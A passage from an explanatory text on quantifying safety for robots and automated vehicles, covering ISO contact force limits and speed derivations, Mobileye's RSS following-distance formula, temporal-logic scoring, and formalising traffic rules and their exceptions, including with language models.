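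The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a device against 100 people, who signalled when the pressure began to hurt. The table uses the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the participants would already have begun to feel pain at the permitted pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to keep any injury below the lowest level of a medical severity scale. One column of the table therefore sets the boundary of "safe" at pain, and the other sets it at slight injury. It takes about three times as much force to injure someone slightly as to cause slight pain, according to earlier work cited in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (Lucas, Behrens and colleagues, 2026).

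The existing force limits come from a literature survey, and nobody has verified them on people. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, says the same of the pressure limits, but that is incorrect. In a later experiment with 112 volunteers, researchers swung a pendulum against different parts of the body, a little faster each time, until the volunteer reported pain. For a free, blunt impact on the chest, they proposed a limit of 110 N, well under half the present 280 N. For the palm, they proposed 330 N, which is above the present limit. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that the standards committees have these results and will consider them in the next revision.

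The current contact limits are now in a full international standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (ISO 10218-2:2025), which took over most of ISO/TS 15066. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the limits went unchanged into an annex. That annex is "informative", so it offers guidance but does not impose requirements. The standard also avoids the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only a whole application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that is harmless with a rubber gripper may be dangerous with a chisel.

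### From a force to a speed

A robot can control its speed before a collision much more easily than the force during one, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. To derive the speed limit, Zanella and colleagues model the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring with stiffness k.

1. The robot slows down and the body part speeds up until they move together. Momentum stays the same, so their common speed is v × m_R / (m_R + m_H). At this moment the spring is at its shortest and the force is at its highest.
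2. By then the two masses have lost kinetic energy equal to ½μv², where μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R). Engineers call μ the reduced mass.
3. The lost energy has gone into the spring. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F² / (2k).
4. Setting the two energies equal, with F at its limit, gives the highest permissible speed: v = F / √(μk).

For a free impact on the chest, F is 280 N. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi report that ISO/TS 15066 gives the chest a stiffness of 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) and an effective mass of 40 kg. ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's mass as the load plus half the mass of its moving parts, so an arm with 16 kg of moving parts that carries 2 kg counts as 10 kg. The reduced mass is then 8 kg, and the speed limit is 280 / √(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 m/s, roughly half of walking pace. At that speed the robot would compress the chest by 11 mm.

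The same calculation for other parts of the body, again with a 10 kg robot, gives very different speeds.

| Body region | Force limit, trapped | Force limit, free impact | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed limit, free impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No allowance | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.14 m/s (using 65 N) |
| Neck | 150 N | 300 N | 50 N/mm | 1.2 kg | 1.30 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.63 m/s |
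| Lower arm | 160 N | 320 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.24 m/s |
| Hand | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.36 m/s |
| Thigh | 220 N | 440 N | 50 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.66 m/s |

The speed limit for the neck is twice the chest's because the formula models the neck as a light object that gives way easily. The higher limit does not mean that hitting a neck is safer. DGUV tells designers to keep the head and neck out of the robot's working area where they can, and never to let the robot touch the eyes or larynx. The speed formula is usable only with such instructions.

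Its inputs are also less certain than two decimal places suggest. Zanella and colleagues explain that the half-the-mass estimate is often too cautious, but that in some postures the arm hits harder than estimated, which makes the calculated speed too high. They also suggest that the robot may move twice as fast if it touches the body over twice the area, since the pressure is spread out. DGUV's rule that both limits apply would often prevent this, and the way people feel pain might be another reason not to allow it. Lucas and colleagues slowly pressed metal squares of three sizes against the arms of 11 men. The largest square had about three times the area of the middle one, but at one point on the upper arm it began to hurt at an average of 32 N, compared with 64 N for the middle one.

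### Keeping a distance instead

Speed and separation monitoring avoids these difficulties by preventing contact with a moving robot. The robot measures how far away people are and slows or stops before anyone can reach it. Suppose someone walks towards an arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. The arm needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds more to stop. The person covers 0.8 m in that time and the arm covers 0.3 m, so the arm must start to react when they are at least 1.1 m apart, plus a margin for sensor errors. ISO puts this calculation in a "normative" annex, which states requirements.

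A robot can also combine the two methods. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes systems that let the arm work fast while people are far away and apply the contact limits only when someone comes close. The same paper reports that the final draft of ISO 10218-2 had a reduced-speed mode in which any contact below 0.25 m/s counted as safe. By the formula above, a 10 kg robot would exceed the limit for the face at 0.14 m/s. The same contact can therefore be safe under one graded definition in a standard and unsafe under another.

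### A safe distance between cars

Drivers' duties are harder to measure than pain. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) tried to measure the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. They worked at Mobileye, a driving technology company, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted an interpretation of the duty that matches how people understand it, does not make cars drive so cautiously that they block traffic, and lets engineers prove that a car follows it.

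RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, among them "Do not cut-in recklessly" and "Right-of-way is given, not taken". The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. To follow it, a car needs enough room to stop even if the car in front brakes hard without warning. RSS calculates this distance, d, as follows:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

If the result is negative, d is zero.

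| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Time the rear car needs to respond | 1 s |
| a | Strongest acceleration of the rear car while it is responding | 2 m/s² |
| b_r | Weakest braking of the rear car after it has responded | 4 or 8 m/s² |
| b_f | Strongest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

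In the worst case, the rear car is still accelerating when the front car brakes. The rear car covers 21 m in the first second and reaches 22 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 60.5 m to stop. The front car needs 25 m to stop. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25, or 56.5 m. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s², it needs only 30.25 m after the first second, and the safe distance falls to 26.25 m.

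Many drivers learn to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which at this speed is 40 m. RSS classes that gap as dangerous under the first assumption and safe under the second, though neither calculation contains a mistake. The rear car's braking figure is a commitment to brake at least that hard when necessary. A wet road or standing passengers, for example, are reasons to commit to less than the car can do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the values to vary with road conditions and between human drivers and machines.

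The guarantee also depends on the front car braking no harder than 8 m/s². A designer could assume that the front car might stop instantly, but then the rear car would need a gap of 81.5 m, and traffic could not flow normally if everyone left that much space. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

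*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved with a computer theorem prover that, under the rule's assumptions, a car following it will not collide with the one in front. A car can hit the one in front only after the gap has become unsafe. From that moment, RSS requires it to limit its acceleration while it responds and then brake at the agreed rate, and the minimum safe gap is exactly long enough for it to do this.

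### Scoring a drive

A safe distance on its own still only separates safe from unsafe. To measure how safe or unsafe a car was, engineers can write the rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements that change over time. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, gives the definitions of signal temporal logic. The language has operators such as "always" and "eventually", so the rule becomes "always, the gap minus the safe distance is at least zero". Each formula has a robustness score, which is positive if the car obeyed the rule and negative if it did not, and the size of the score shows by how much.

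This rule's score at a single moment is the gap minus the safe distance. A 40 m gap scores 40 − 56.5 = −16.5 m if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², and 40 − 26.25 = +13.75 m if it brakes at 8 m/s².

A rule that something must "always" hold gives a whole drive the lowest score it had at any moment. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) illustrates this with a rule that two cars must never be less than two metres apart, where the score depends only on when they were closest. A car that was 16.5 m too close for one second therefore scores the same as one that was that close for an hour. Scores that use averages can differ between these drives, but they may let an hour of good driving make up for a second of dangerous driving. The 52 programmers in the speed-limit experiment faced a similar choice.

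Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, used the RSS distance to define danger in formulas for testing automated vehicles. They found that this left few parameters to tune, which makes the formulas easier to manage, but changing one parameter still shifted the score described above by 30 m. Errors in the underlying measure have a similar effect. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) points out that inaccuracy in the score for one part of a formula carries through to the score for the whole.

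### What IEEE 2846 settles

IEEE 2846, a standard published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in 2022, lists the minimum set of assumptions that a vehicle's safety model must make about how other road users may move. A manufacturer that follows it cannot leave out the possibility that the car in front will brake. The standard also gives engineers at different companies common terms for discussing these assumptions.

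According to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), the standard covers only assumptions about motion. It mentions that regulators or manufacturers need to refine these assumptions but does not explain how they should change with the operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle can drive itself. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard contains no procedure for checking whether a vehicle conforms, does not prescribe how the vehicle itself should behave, and does not guarantee that two conforming vehicles will be safe when they meet.

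In the example above, IEEE 2846 would therefore require some assumption about the front car's braking, but it would not specify whether to use 4 or 8 m/s² for the rear car's braking. That value alone determined whether the gap was classed as dangerous or safe.

Researchers can fill in some of the values from observation. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) used recordings of real traffic to derive limits on road users' motion in four kinds of scenario. The standard covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, a phrase also used in product-safety law. Recordings can show how often drivers brake at a given rate, but not how rare hard braking must be before a car may disregard it.

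The assumptions also cover only what the automated vehicle may expect from people. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes also specifying what people may reasonably expect from the vehicle. Such a rule might have covered Google's slow car in Mountain View.

### Fuzzy degrees and injury scales

Some graded definitions use constructed scales rather than physical quantities such as force or distance. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. A designer might decide that a person within half a metre of the robot is "near" to degree 1, a person more than two metres away to degree 0, and that the degree falls evenly in between. Someone one metre away is then "near" to degree 0.67. This lets the robot slow down gradually instead of stopping abruptly at a boundary. However, no experiment could show that 0.67 is wrong, whereas a pain study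 can show that a force of 280 N hurts.

Injury scales are closer to the evidence. The Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors and car-safety researchers use, ranks injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (usually fatal), and DGUV's force limits are meant to prevent even level 1. The levels are not evenly spaced, so an engineer cannot treat two injuries at level 2 as equivalent to one at level 4. A robot choosing between a likely bruise and an unlikely fracture needs a way to weigh them, which the scale does not provide.

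### The case for grading

The main advantage of a graded definition is that designers can see how much a small gain in safety would reduce a robot's output. Zanella and colleagues note that a robot could satisfy the safety standards by staying switched off, so a useful definition has to help people compare safety with work done. If engineers halve the effective mass of the robot in the chest example to 5 kg, its speed limit rises from 0.63 to 0.84 m/s with no increase in the force on the worker. They could not use the rule "move safely" to work out that a lighter arm was worth building.

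Grading also gives early warning of violations. A car whose score drops from +13.75 m to +3 m in a few seconds is still obeying the rule, but it can slow down before breaking it. A company could also compare scores before and after a software update, and might notice that its cars had begun to follow more closely before any of them broke the rule.

Outsiders can also check the choices behind a number. Someone who thinks 26.25 m is too short can ask why the manufacturer assumed braking at 8 m/s², and test whether its cars brake that hard in the rain. That argument is much harder to have about a car that learned its following distance from examples and contains no explicit rule.

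### Judgement inside the numbers

Critics can object that a graded definition only moves the judgement into the parameters, where fewer people will notice it. The examples above largely support this objection. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving as fundamentally social, since it depends on what a particular society accepts.

Contact limits have the same problem. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* tested 40 men at 29 points on the body. Depending on the point, pain began at 24 to 107 N on average, and became unbearable at 90 to 430 N. A committee that defined "safe" as "bearable" could therefore allow roughly four times as much force as one that defined it as "painless", and measurements could not prove either definition wrong.

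The reply is that a committee is better placed than a robot to make the judgement. A committee can take months to choose a number, hear from trade unions and manufacturers, and apply the result to every machine, while a robot would have to judge in a fraction of a second. This reply is strong when a public body chooses the number, but weaker for following distances, where Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to decide but IEEE 2846 leaves much of the choice to others. Access to the standards also matters. ISO sells the 2025 robot standard for 227 Swiss francs, so a worker who wants to know how hard a robot may hit people has to buy it or find DGUV's free guide.

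### Children and other people outside the data

The contact limits come from tests on adults, often from a narrow group. The Mainz participants were healthy adults. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men. Lucas and colleagues tested men aged 23 to 58. They cite evidence that older people feel pain at lower pressures and that young women tend to feel it sooner than men of the same age.

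Every input to the speed formula would be different for a child, and correcting only some of them could make the limit less safe. If an engineer adapts the chest example to a child by lowering the effective mass from 40 kg to 15 kg, but keeps the adult values for force and stiffness because there are no others, the permitted speed rises from 0.63 to 0.72 m/s, since a lighter body gives way more easily. An arm at the height of an adult's chest could also hit a child in the face, where the adult limit is only 0.14 m/s.

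ISO 10218-2:2025 does not cover children. Its scope excludes consumer products and places to which the public has access, and its introduction describes the people around the robot as "working adults". That is reasonable for factories, but ISO/TS 15066 added that its safety principles "can be useful to other areas of robotics", and a company that builds a robot for the home has few other figures to use. Researchers cannot ethically hurt children to measure their pain thresholds, so limits for children will have to rest on indirect evidence and generous margins.

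This is a gap in the data, not a case of open texture, because people already know that robots may hit children. The formula helps by showing which three values for a child's body are missing.

### Contacts outside the table

A table can also fail because a contact does not fit its categories. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found an example in how ISO/TS 15066 defines two kinds of contact. The specification first defines "quasi-static" contact as contact with a body part that cannot move away, and "transient" contact as contact with one that can recoil. It later adds that quasi-static contact lasts for an extended time and that transient contact is short.

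Many newer robots detect a collision and pull back immediately. If such a robot hits a hand lying on a table, the hand cannot move away, but the contact is very brief. Under the earlier definitions this contact is quasi-static, but under the later ones it is neither quasi-static nor transient. Kirschner and colleagues list five ways of assessing such contact.

Two readings of the specification give very different speed limits for the same 10 kg robot. An engineer who treats the contact as transient and uses the normal mass of a hand gets a limit of 1.36 m/s. Another engineer might also treat the contact as transient but assign the hand infinite mass, because a hand pressed against a table cannot recoil. The limit is then 0.32 m/s. Both engineers have measured everything correctly and can claim to be following the specification.

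This shows that a table of numbers can also have open texture. The definitions work as long as being trapped and being pressed for a long time occur together, but with robots that pull back, they no longer always do. The roles covered by the word "mother" became separated in the same way.

Engineers who are unsure which category applies can use the strictest one. Where someone might become trapped, Zanella and colleagues recommend assuming that the body part cannot move, because the resulting limit also protects a person who can move. This makes the robot slower. The speed limit for the chest, for example, drops from 0.63 to 0.28 m/s.

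Standards bodies can also add categories. A draft of ISO's *Safety of machinery — Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts* sorts contacts into five groups by type and frequency, including sliding contacts, which can scrape the skin. This improves on the older table, which has no column for how often a robot touches someone. A robot could tap a worker's shoulder 400 times a shift and still meet every limit in that table, but few people would call it safe.

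### Open texture in exact definitions

Waismann's claim that sharper rules can cure vagueness but not open texture also applies to adding more categories. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ran into this problem while building RSS. They began with the idea that a driver hit from behind is not at fault, then thought of a car that rolls backwards down a hill into the one behind it, and of a car that reverses quickly into a parking space. Their first formula assumes that both cars are moving forwards, so they wrote a second definition for cars moving towards each other.

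They found these cases by thinking carefully, but others remain. Suppose a mattress has slipped off the roof of the car in front and is dragging behind it on a strap. RSS measures the gap to the rearmost point of the front car. The bumper is 28 m away and the mattress 25 m. If the safe distance is 26.25 m, the score is −1.25 m if the mattress counts as part of the car and +1.75 m if it doesn't. Hitting a mattress is much less serious than hitting a bumper, so it isn't obvious that the mattress should count in full.

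A number can make such a case harder to notice. A person judging whether the gap was "safe" would at least have looked at the mattress, but software that has always measured to the bumper will report +1.75 m, with no sign that there was a question to decide.

Defenders of graded definitions can accept all this and still think them worthwhile. Most gaps between cars don't raise the mattress problem, and for those a formula is more consistent than a word. Engineers can also check whether the assumptions behind a number hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* did this in simulation, using monitors that compared the cars' movements with the mathematical model and reported where the two disagreed. A similar monitor on a real car could detect that the front car had braked at 10 m/s² when the model allowed for 8, but not that nobody had decided where the front car ends.

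## Machine-readable rules and their exceptions

Graded definitions measure single conditions, such as a force or a gap, but whether a car may cross a solid line to get around an obstacle depends on how one rule limits another. Machine-readable rules, which are written in a formal language that a computer can check or follow, can express this relation.

Weng, Chen and Sun proposed Legal Machine Language for writing a robot's safety rules in machine-readable form, and based it on two principles. "Code is Law" comes from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued that software constrains people much as law does, because a programmer can leave out the forbidden option. "Embedded Ethics" follows the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who wanted to build the laws of war into military robots so that they could not fire unlawfully. Under these principles, engineers would build the duty not to obstruct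 people into a delivery robot, so that nobody would have to enforce it after the robot had blocked the pavement.

*Safety Intelligence and Legal Machine Language* (Weng, Chen and Sun, 2019) describes a later version, a language that uses non-verbal information from a robot's sensors and actuators (the motors and other parts that move it). Roboticists would design a "biomorphic nerve reflex system", presumably something like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove, and legal scholars would define the safety content. A reflex suits a rule such as "stop if the force on the arm exceeds 140 N", but it is hard to imagine one for "obstruct". The proposal assigns the work to these two groups but leaves most of it undone, so anyone who wanted to write "do not obstruct" in the language would still need a vocabulary, a grammar and a way to choose between conflicting rules.

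Researchers in AI and law have built all three for parts of traffic law. Attempts to write law as a program predate the proposal. Marek Sergot and colleagues wrote the British Nationality Act as a program in 1986, and Nienke den Haan and Joost Breuker formalised some Dutch traffic rules in 1991.

### A lorry in the way

Morignot and Nashashibi (2012), in *An Ontology-Based Approach to Relax Traffic Regulation for Autonomous Vehicle Assistance*, start with a lorry stopped in the lane ahead, its engine off and its rear door open, while people carry furniture from it into a nearby flat. There is a solid line on one side of the lane and a pavement on the other. A car that obeys the line has to wait until the unloading is finished. A human driver would probably wait a while, check for oncoming traffic and drive round the lorry. Morignot and Nashashibi expect that nobody would object, and that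 a police officer might even order the driver to do it.

In plain words, a machine-readable version needs a prohibition, an exception and a priority between them:

- Line rule: if a solid line separates the car's lane from the oncoming lane, the car must not enter the oncoming lane.
- Obstruction exception: if a stationary vehicle blocks the car's lane and the oncoming lane is clear, the car may enter the oncoming lane to get past.
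- Priority: where both apply, the obstruction exception defeats the line rule.

The line rule is therefore defeasible, but the law itself may not contain the obstruction exception. Morignot and Nashashibi assumed that it did not and described crossing the line as "illegal" but practical. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 rules that German courts have drawn from the solid white line. One forbids crossing it to pass a car that has stopped to turn left. Another allows drivers to cross "only in exceptional cases", which may or may not include the lorry. If the law has no obstruction exception, a company that programs one has decided to break the law and expects the police to tolerate it.

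### From legal words to conditions

The first step in translation, choosing the provision, already takes legal judgement. The rules on overtaking might apply to the lorry, in addition to the rule on the line. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) points out that neither the German traffic code nor the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic defines overtaking. Earlier researchers had taken it to mean changing lane, passing and returning, but German courts had held that passing is enough.

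The next step is to turn each term into a predicate, a condition that is either true or false of the scene. Morignot and Nashashibi, for example, first defined a "clear" lane as one with no other vehicle on it, so their car would wait even if the only oncoming car were a kilometre away. They also mention a variant that accounts for the vehicles' speeds and the time needed to overtake.

Suppose the car needs 30 m of road to get round the lorry and back into its lane, and accelerates from rest at 2 m/s². The manoeuvre takes about 5.5 seconds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 76 m in that time, so it must be at least 106 m away when the manoeuvre starts. At 70 km/h it must be at least 137 m away. If the nearest bend is 120 m ahead, the lane is clear if we assume that drivers keep to 50 km/h, but not if we assume that some drive at 70 km/h.

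Morignot and Nashashibi handled the waiting time with a property called "DriverEmotion". The car stays behind the lorry while the value is "Relaxed" and may cross when it changes to "Nervous". They left another mechanism to connect the value to a clock. They considered the right length of time a question for cognitive psychology, though finding out how long drivers wait would not establish how long a car should.

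### Stating what happens when

Rules about driving often depend on the order of events. To state it, Esterle and colleagues used linear temporal logic, a relative of the signal temporal logic that engineers use to score drives. Besides "always" and "eventually", it has operators for "next" and "until". They split each rule into a premise, which describes when it applies, and a conclusion, which describes the required behaviour. Exceptions go into the premise with a "not" in front of them. Their own rules leave out lane markings, but by the same method the line rule becomes:

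□ ((own ∧ solid ∧ ¬exception) → ○ own)

The symbol □ means "always", ∧ "and", ¬ "not", → "if … then" and ○ "at the next moment". The formula requires that whenever the car is in its own lane beside a solid line and no exception applies, it is still in its own lane at the next moment.

The formula tests only the moment when the robot car leaves its lane. A simpler one, "never be in the oncoming lane unless an exception holds", would register a breach if an oncoming car appeared when the robot car was already beside the lorry. A planner that tried to end the breach by stopping there would leave the car in almost the worst place to stop. German courts have dealt with a similar problem. Under one of the rules that Zin and colleagues list, a driver who is still overtaking when a solid line begins must break off if the manoeuvre would need the other lane.

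Linear temporal logic can express the order of events but not their duration. To require that a lorry has been stationary for 60 seconds, a programmer can use metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators. Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues used it to formalise German motorway rules in 2020. Zin and colleagues report that Maierhofer's team extracted the rules, made them concrete, defined predicates and then built the formulas, and that later projects still use this process as a model.

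Esterle and colleagues also had to put numbers on the exceptions. German law lets drivers ignore the duty to keep right if "traffic density justifies" it, but they found no density values that an automated car could use. In their tests, they counted traffic as dense if a vehicle had at least eight others within 20 m. The law also requires a "substantially higher" speed for overtaking. A court had set the minimum difference at 10 km/h for lorries, so the researchers used the same figure for cars.

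They then ran their formulas on recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China. About 1% of vehicles in the German recording broke the rule on merging in turn. Drivers in the German recording were too close to the vehicle in front about 8% of the time, compared with 4% in the Chinese one. In both recordings, around a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind. Such tests are good for finding serious mistakes in the formulas, because if nearly everyone seems to break a rule, its formula is probably wrong. A violation rate of a quarter is harder to interpret, because the recordings cannot show whether the drivers were careless or the formula is stricter than the law.

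### Ranking rules that conflict

Writing exceptions into a rule's premise works well when there are few of them. For longer lists, researchers often use defeasible deontic logic, which deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions. When two applicable rules support opposite conclusions, a ranking determines which prevails. In the lorry example, the line rule supports "must not enter" and the obstruction exception supports "may enter". The exception has stated priority, so the car may enter. Without that priority, neither conclusion would follow, and the car would need some other basis for choosing.

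Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues apply this logic to Queensland's overtaking rules in a paper in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022). Working by hand, they identify the basic terms, then the obligations, prohibitions and permissions, then the if-then structure, and finally write the result in the logic. They chose it partly because they consider phrases such as "can safely overtake" almost impossible for an automated vehicle to follow as they stand. The logic can express that one rule about safe overtaking defeats another, but someone still has to supply a test for "safely".

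The law often provides the ranking. Prakken gives examples from Dutch law, where traffic signs prevail over general rules, temporary signs over permanent ones, and instructions from police officers over both. If speed limits conflict, the lowest applies. In 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court settled a conflict that the legislation had left open, holding that drivers making special manoeuvres, such as reversing, must give way regardless of the other priority rules. But Esterle and colleagues found that the German rule on merging in turn contradicts the right of way of traffic on the main carriageway, and that the code makes neither an exception to the other.

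Prakken considers the technical problem of representing ranked rules essentially solved. Programmers can keep the rules and the ranking separate, which stays close to the statute, or have a program convert the ranking into explicit exception clauses. With the second approach, the line rule would end with "and there is no exception to the line rule", followed by a list of everything that counts as one. Explicit clauses make it easier to link a piece of the car's behaviour to a single rule, but the list has to be closed before a program can use it. Prakken's own example, on the duty to keep right, names traffic jams and police instructions, then ends with three dots and "other exceptions".

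In *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Sartor and Wyner write parts of the British Highway Code in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software converts into Prolog, a programming language built on logical rules. In their version of Rule 171, a vehicle must stop behind the line at a junction if it sees a stop sign and a solid white line across the road, and "it is not the case that there is an exception for the vehicle". Prolog treats that last condition as true whenever it fails to prove that an exception exists. If nobody has listed a situation as an exception, the program therefore behaves as though somebody had considered it and decided against an exception.

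Sartor and Wyner accept that nobody can list every abnormal situation in advance, so they let the vehicle supply its own exception while driving. In their sample code, any justification is enough, and being in a hurry could be one. A separate program, the "validator", acts as a police officer or judge and decides whether to impose a penalty. Each simulated car has a stock of penalty points and becomes less likely to break rules as it loses them. They present this as a proof of concept. This approach avoids a closed list of exceptions, but the validator now has to judge what counts as a good justification after the car has acted.

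### Rulebooks

In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed ranking rules to choose between plans. Each rule in a rulebook has a measure of how badly a plan violates it, much like the robustness scores for a drive. The planner compares plans on the most important rule first and uses a lower rule only to break a tie. According to Bhuiyan and colleagues, Censi's group tested 15 rules in three situations, including an unavoidable collision, and would have to change the priorities for a different country.

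A rulebook for a car stuck behind an unloading lorry might rank "do not endanger anyone" first, "do not cross a solid line" second and "make progress" third. If the oncoming lane is empty, both waiting and crossing satisfy the safety rule. Only waiting satisfies the line rule, so the car waits, however long the unloading takes. If the designer ranks progress above the line rule, the car crosses at once, even if it would save only two seconds. A sensible driver would wait for a while and then cross, which neither order produces.

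The designer can make the car wait behind an obstruction before crossing the line by replacing "make progress" with "do not stand behind an obstruction for more than two minutes" and ranking this rule above the one against crossing the line. For the first two minutes, waiting breaks neither rule, so the car stays. After that, waiting breaks the higher-ranked rule, so the car crosses the line. The ranking works only because the designer has decided how long the car should wait.

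### Other things that block a lane

The obstruction exception was written with a furniture lorry in mind, but it applies to any stationary vehicle that blocks the lane. The table shows what happens when the obstruction is not a stationary vehicle.

| What blocks the lane | What the exception permits | Repair | New doubtful case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A queue at traffic lights | Driving past the whole queue on the wrong side of the road | Exclude vehicles that are "waiting in traffic" | A lorry that has stopped in the road until a loading bay becomes free |
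| A school bus picking up children | Passing the bus while children cross | Require the car to stay behind a school bus that is "loading", and rank this above the exception | A school bus that has broken down with its stop arm out |
| A police car parked across the lane as a cordon | Driving round it into the closed street | Rank "police instructions" above the exception | An empty police car whose officers have gone into a shop |

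All three repairs are worth making. Cars often meet queues but rarely meet broken-down school buses, so each repair replaces a common problem with a rarer one. The law also partly answers some of the new doubts. The German ruling on cars waiting to turn left suggests that a short stop for traffic does not justify crossing the line.

But each repair to a rule depends on another open-textured term, and the law behind the rule may not fit the case. The Dutch duty to follow police instructions, as Prakken quotes it, concerns instructions that officials give verbally or by gesture. A police car parked across a street is not obviously either, though drivers understand it as an instruction to stop. A programmer can add "or by placing a vehicle across the road", but must then decide how the robot distinguishes placing from parking.

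More rules also mean more possible conflicts. The line rule, its original exception and the three repairs make five rules, which form ten pairs. A set of 111 rules has 6,105 pairs. Most pairs never conflict, but somebody has to establish that. Ranking one pair wrongly can be serious, as when Waymo's software put clearing the way for a bus above staying stopped behind it.

### How much of a traffic code goes into logic

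Regulators have given companies a reason to make traffic rules machine-readable. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires the system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates, and no lawyer can inspect every simulated drive. Westhofen and colleagues (in Borges et al.) worked with a carmaker, a law firm and a software company on the German rules for motorway driving.

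Of more than 160 relevant rules, 111 were formalised at least in part, and most of the others define terms. About 69 of the 111 rules (62%) were formalised completely. The rest were left incomplete by fewer than 60 of the more than 600 terms in the rules, which could not be completely defined. Half of those terms were vague legal concepts.

Westhofen and colleagues wrote strict and loose versions of many doubtful terms. German law requires drivers to "generally" keep enough distance, which allows for exceptions such as convoys. The program reports a definite violation only if the gap is too short, the vehicles are not in a convoy and the speed is over 10 m/s. It reports definite compliance if the gap is long enough or the vehicles are in a convoy. It gives neither verdict for a car that follows too closely at 5 m/s outside a convoy.

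A region without a verdict represents Hart's penumbra more accurately than a single threshold does, because the program can report that its rule gives no answer. A designer could do the same for the lorry by describing both a lane that is certainly blocked and a lane that might be. However, the region covers only doubts that somebody anticipated. If one car is towing another on a short rope at 15 m/s, the program reports a definite violation unless somebody has allowed for towing.

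The project also showed that engineers and lawyers can use the same word for different things. In an example from Westhofen and colleagues, an engineer trains the perception software only on vehicles with wheels on the road, while the lawyer also counts trams and trains as vehicles. The car could then behave unlawfully near a tram even if every formula were correct.

### Translation by language models

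Formalising rules by hand is slow, so recent projects have tried to automate it. Jian and colleagues started with the task of choosing which provisions apply to a situation. They divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and labelled each by hand with the situations it covers, using 227 tags such as "T-intersection". They then used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to assign the tags.

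The plain model found 95.6% of the tags that applied (its recall), but its precision was only 0.19, so about four in five of the tags it chose were wrong. If a provision mentioned traffic lights, the model often added "intersection" or "crosswalk", because these usually occur together on real roads. Jian and colleagues improved the result by training a short prompt for each tag. Precision rose to 0.76 with almost no loss of correct tags. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, reached 0.80, compared with 0.51 for the best alternative they tested. Much stronger models now exist, so the plain model's figures are a poor guide to what language models can do at the end of 2026.

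Next, the program collects every provision whose tags are all present in the scene and turns it into duties and prohibitions. Its output scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions on a measure of word overlap with human-written requirements. Under this selection method, an extra fact about the scene can add a provision but never remove one. If a police officer waves the car across the solid line, the program may retrieve the duty to obey the officer, but it will also retrieve the line rule. The procedure that Jian and colleagues describe has no step for ranking the two.

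They also tested the system as a monitor on real roads, with simulated traffic around 20 automated vehicles from Chinese research institutions. It recorded 85% of the vehicles illegally crossing lane markings, including double solid lines, and experts confirmed its findings. The researchers had designed the 15 test scenarios to provoke violations, so the figure does not describe ordinary driving. It does suggest that many of these vehicles treated a solid line as road they could physically cross. Jian and colleagues add that future systems should be able to justify a temporary departure from a rule in a safety-critical situation, which theirs does not yet do.

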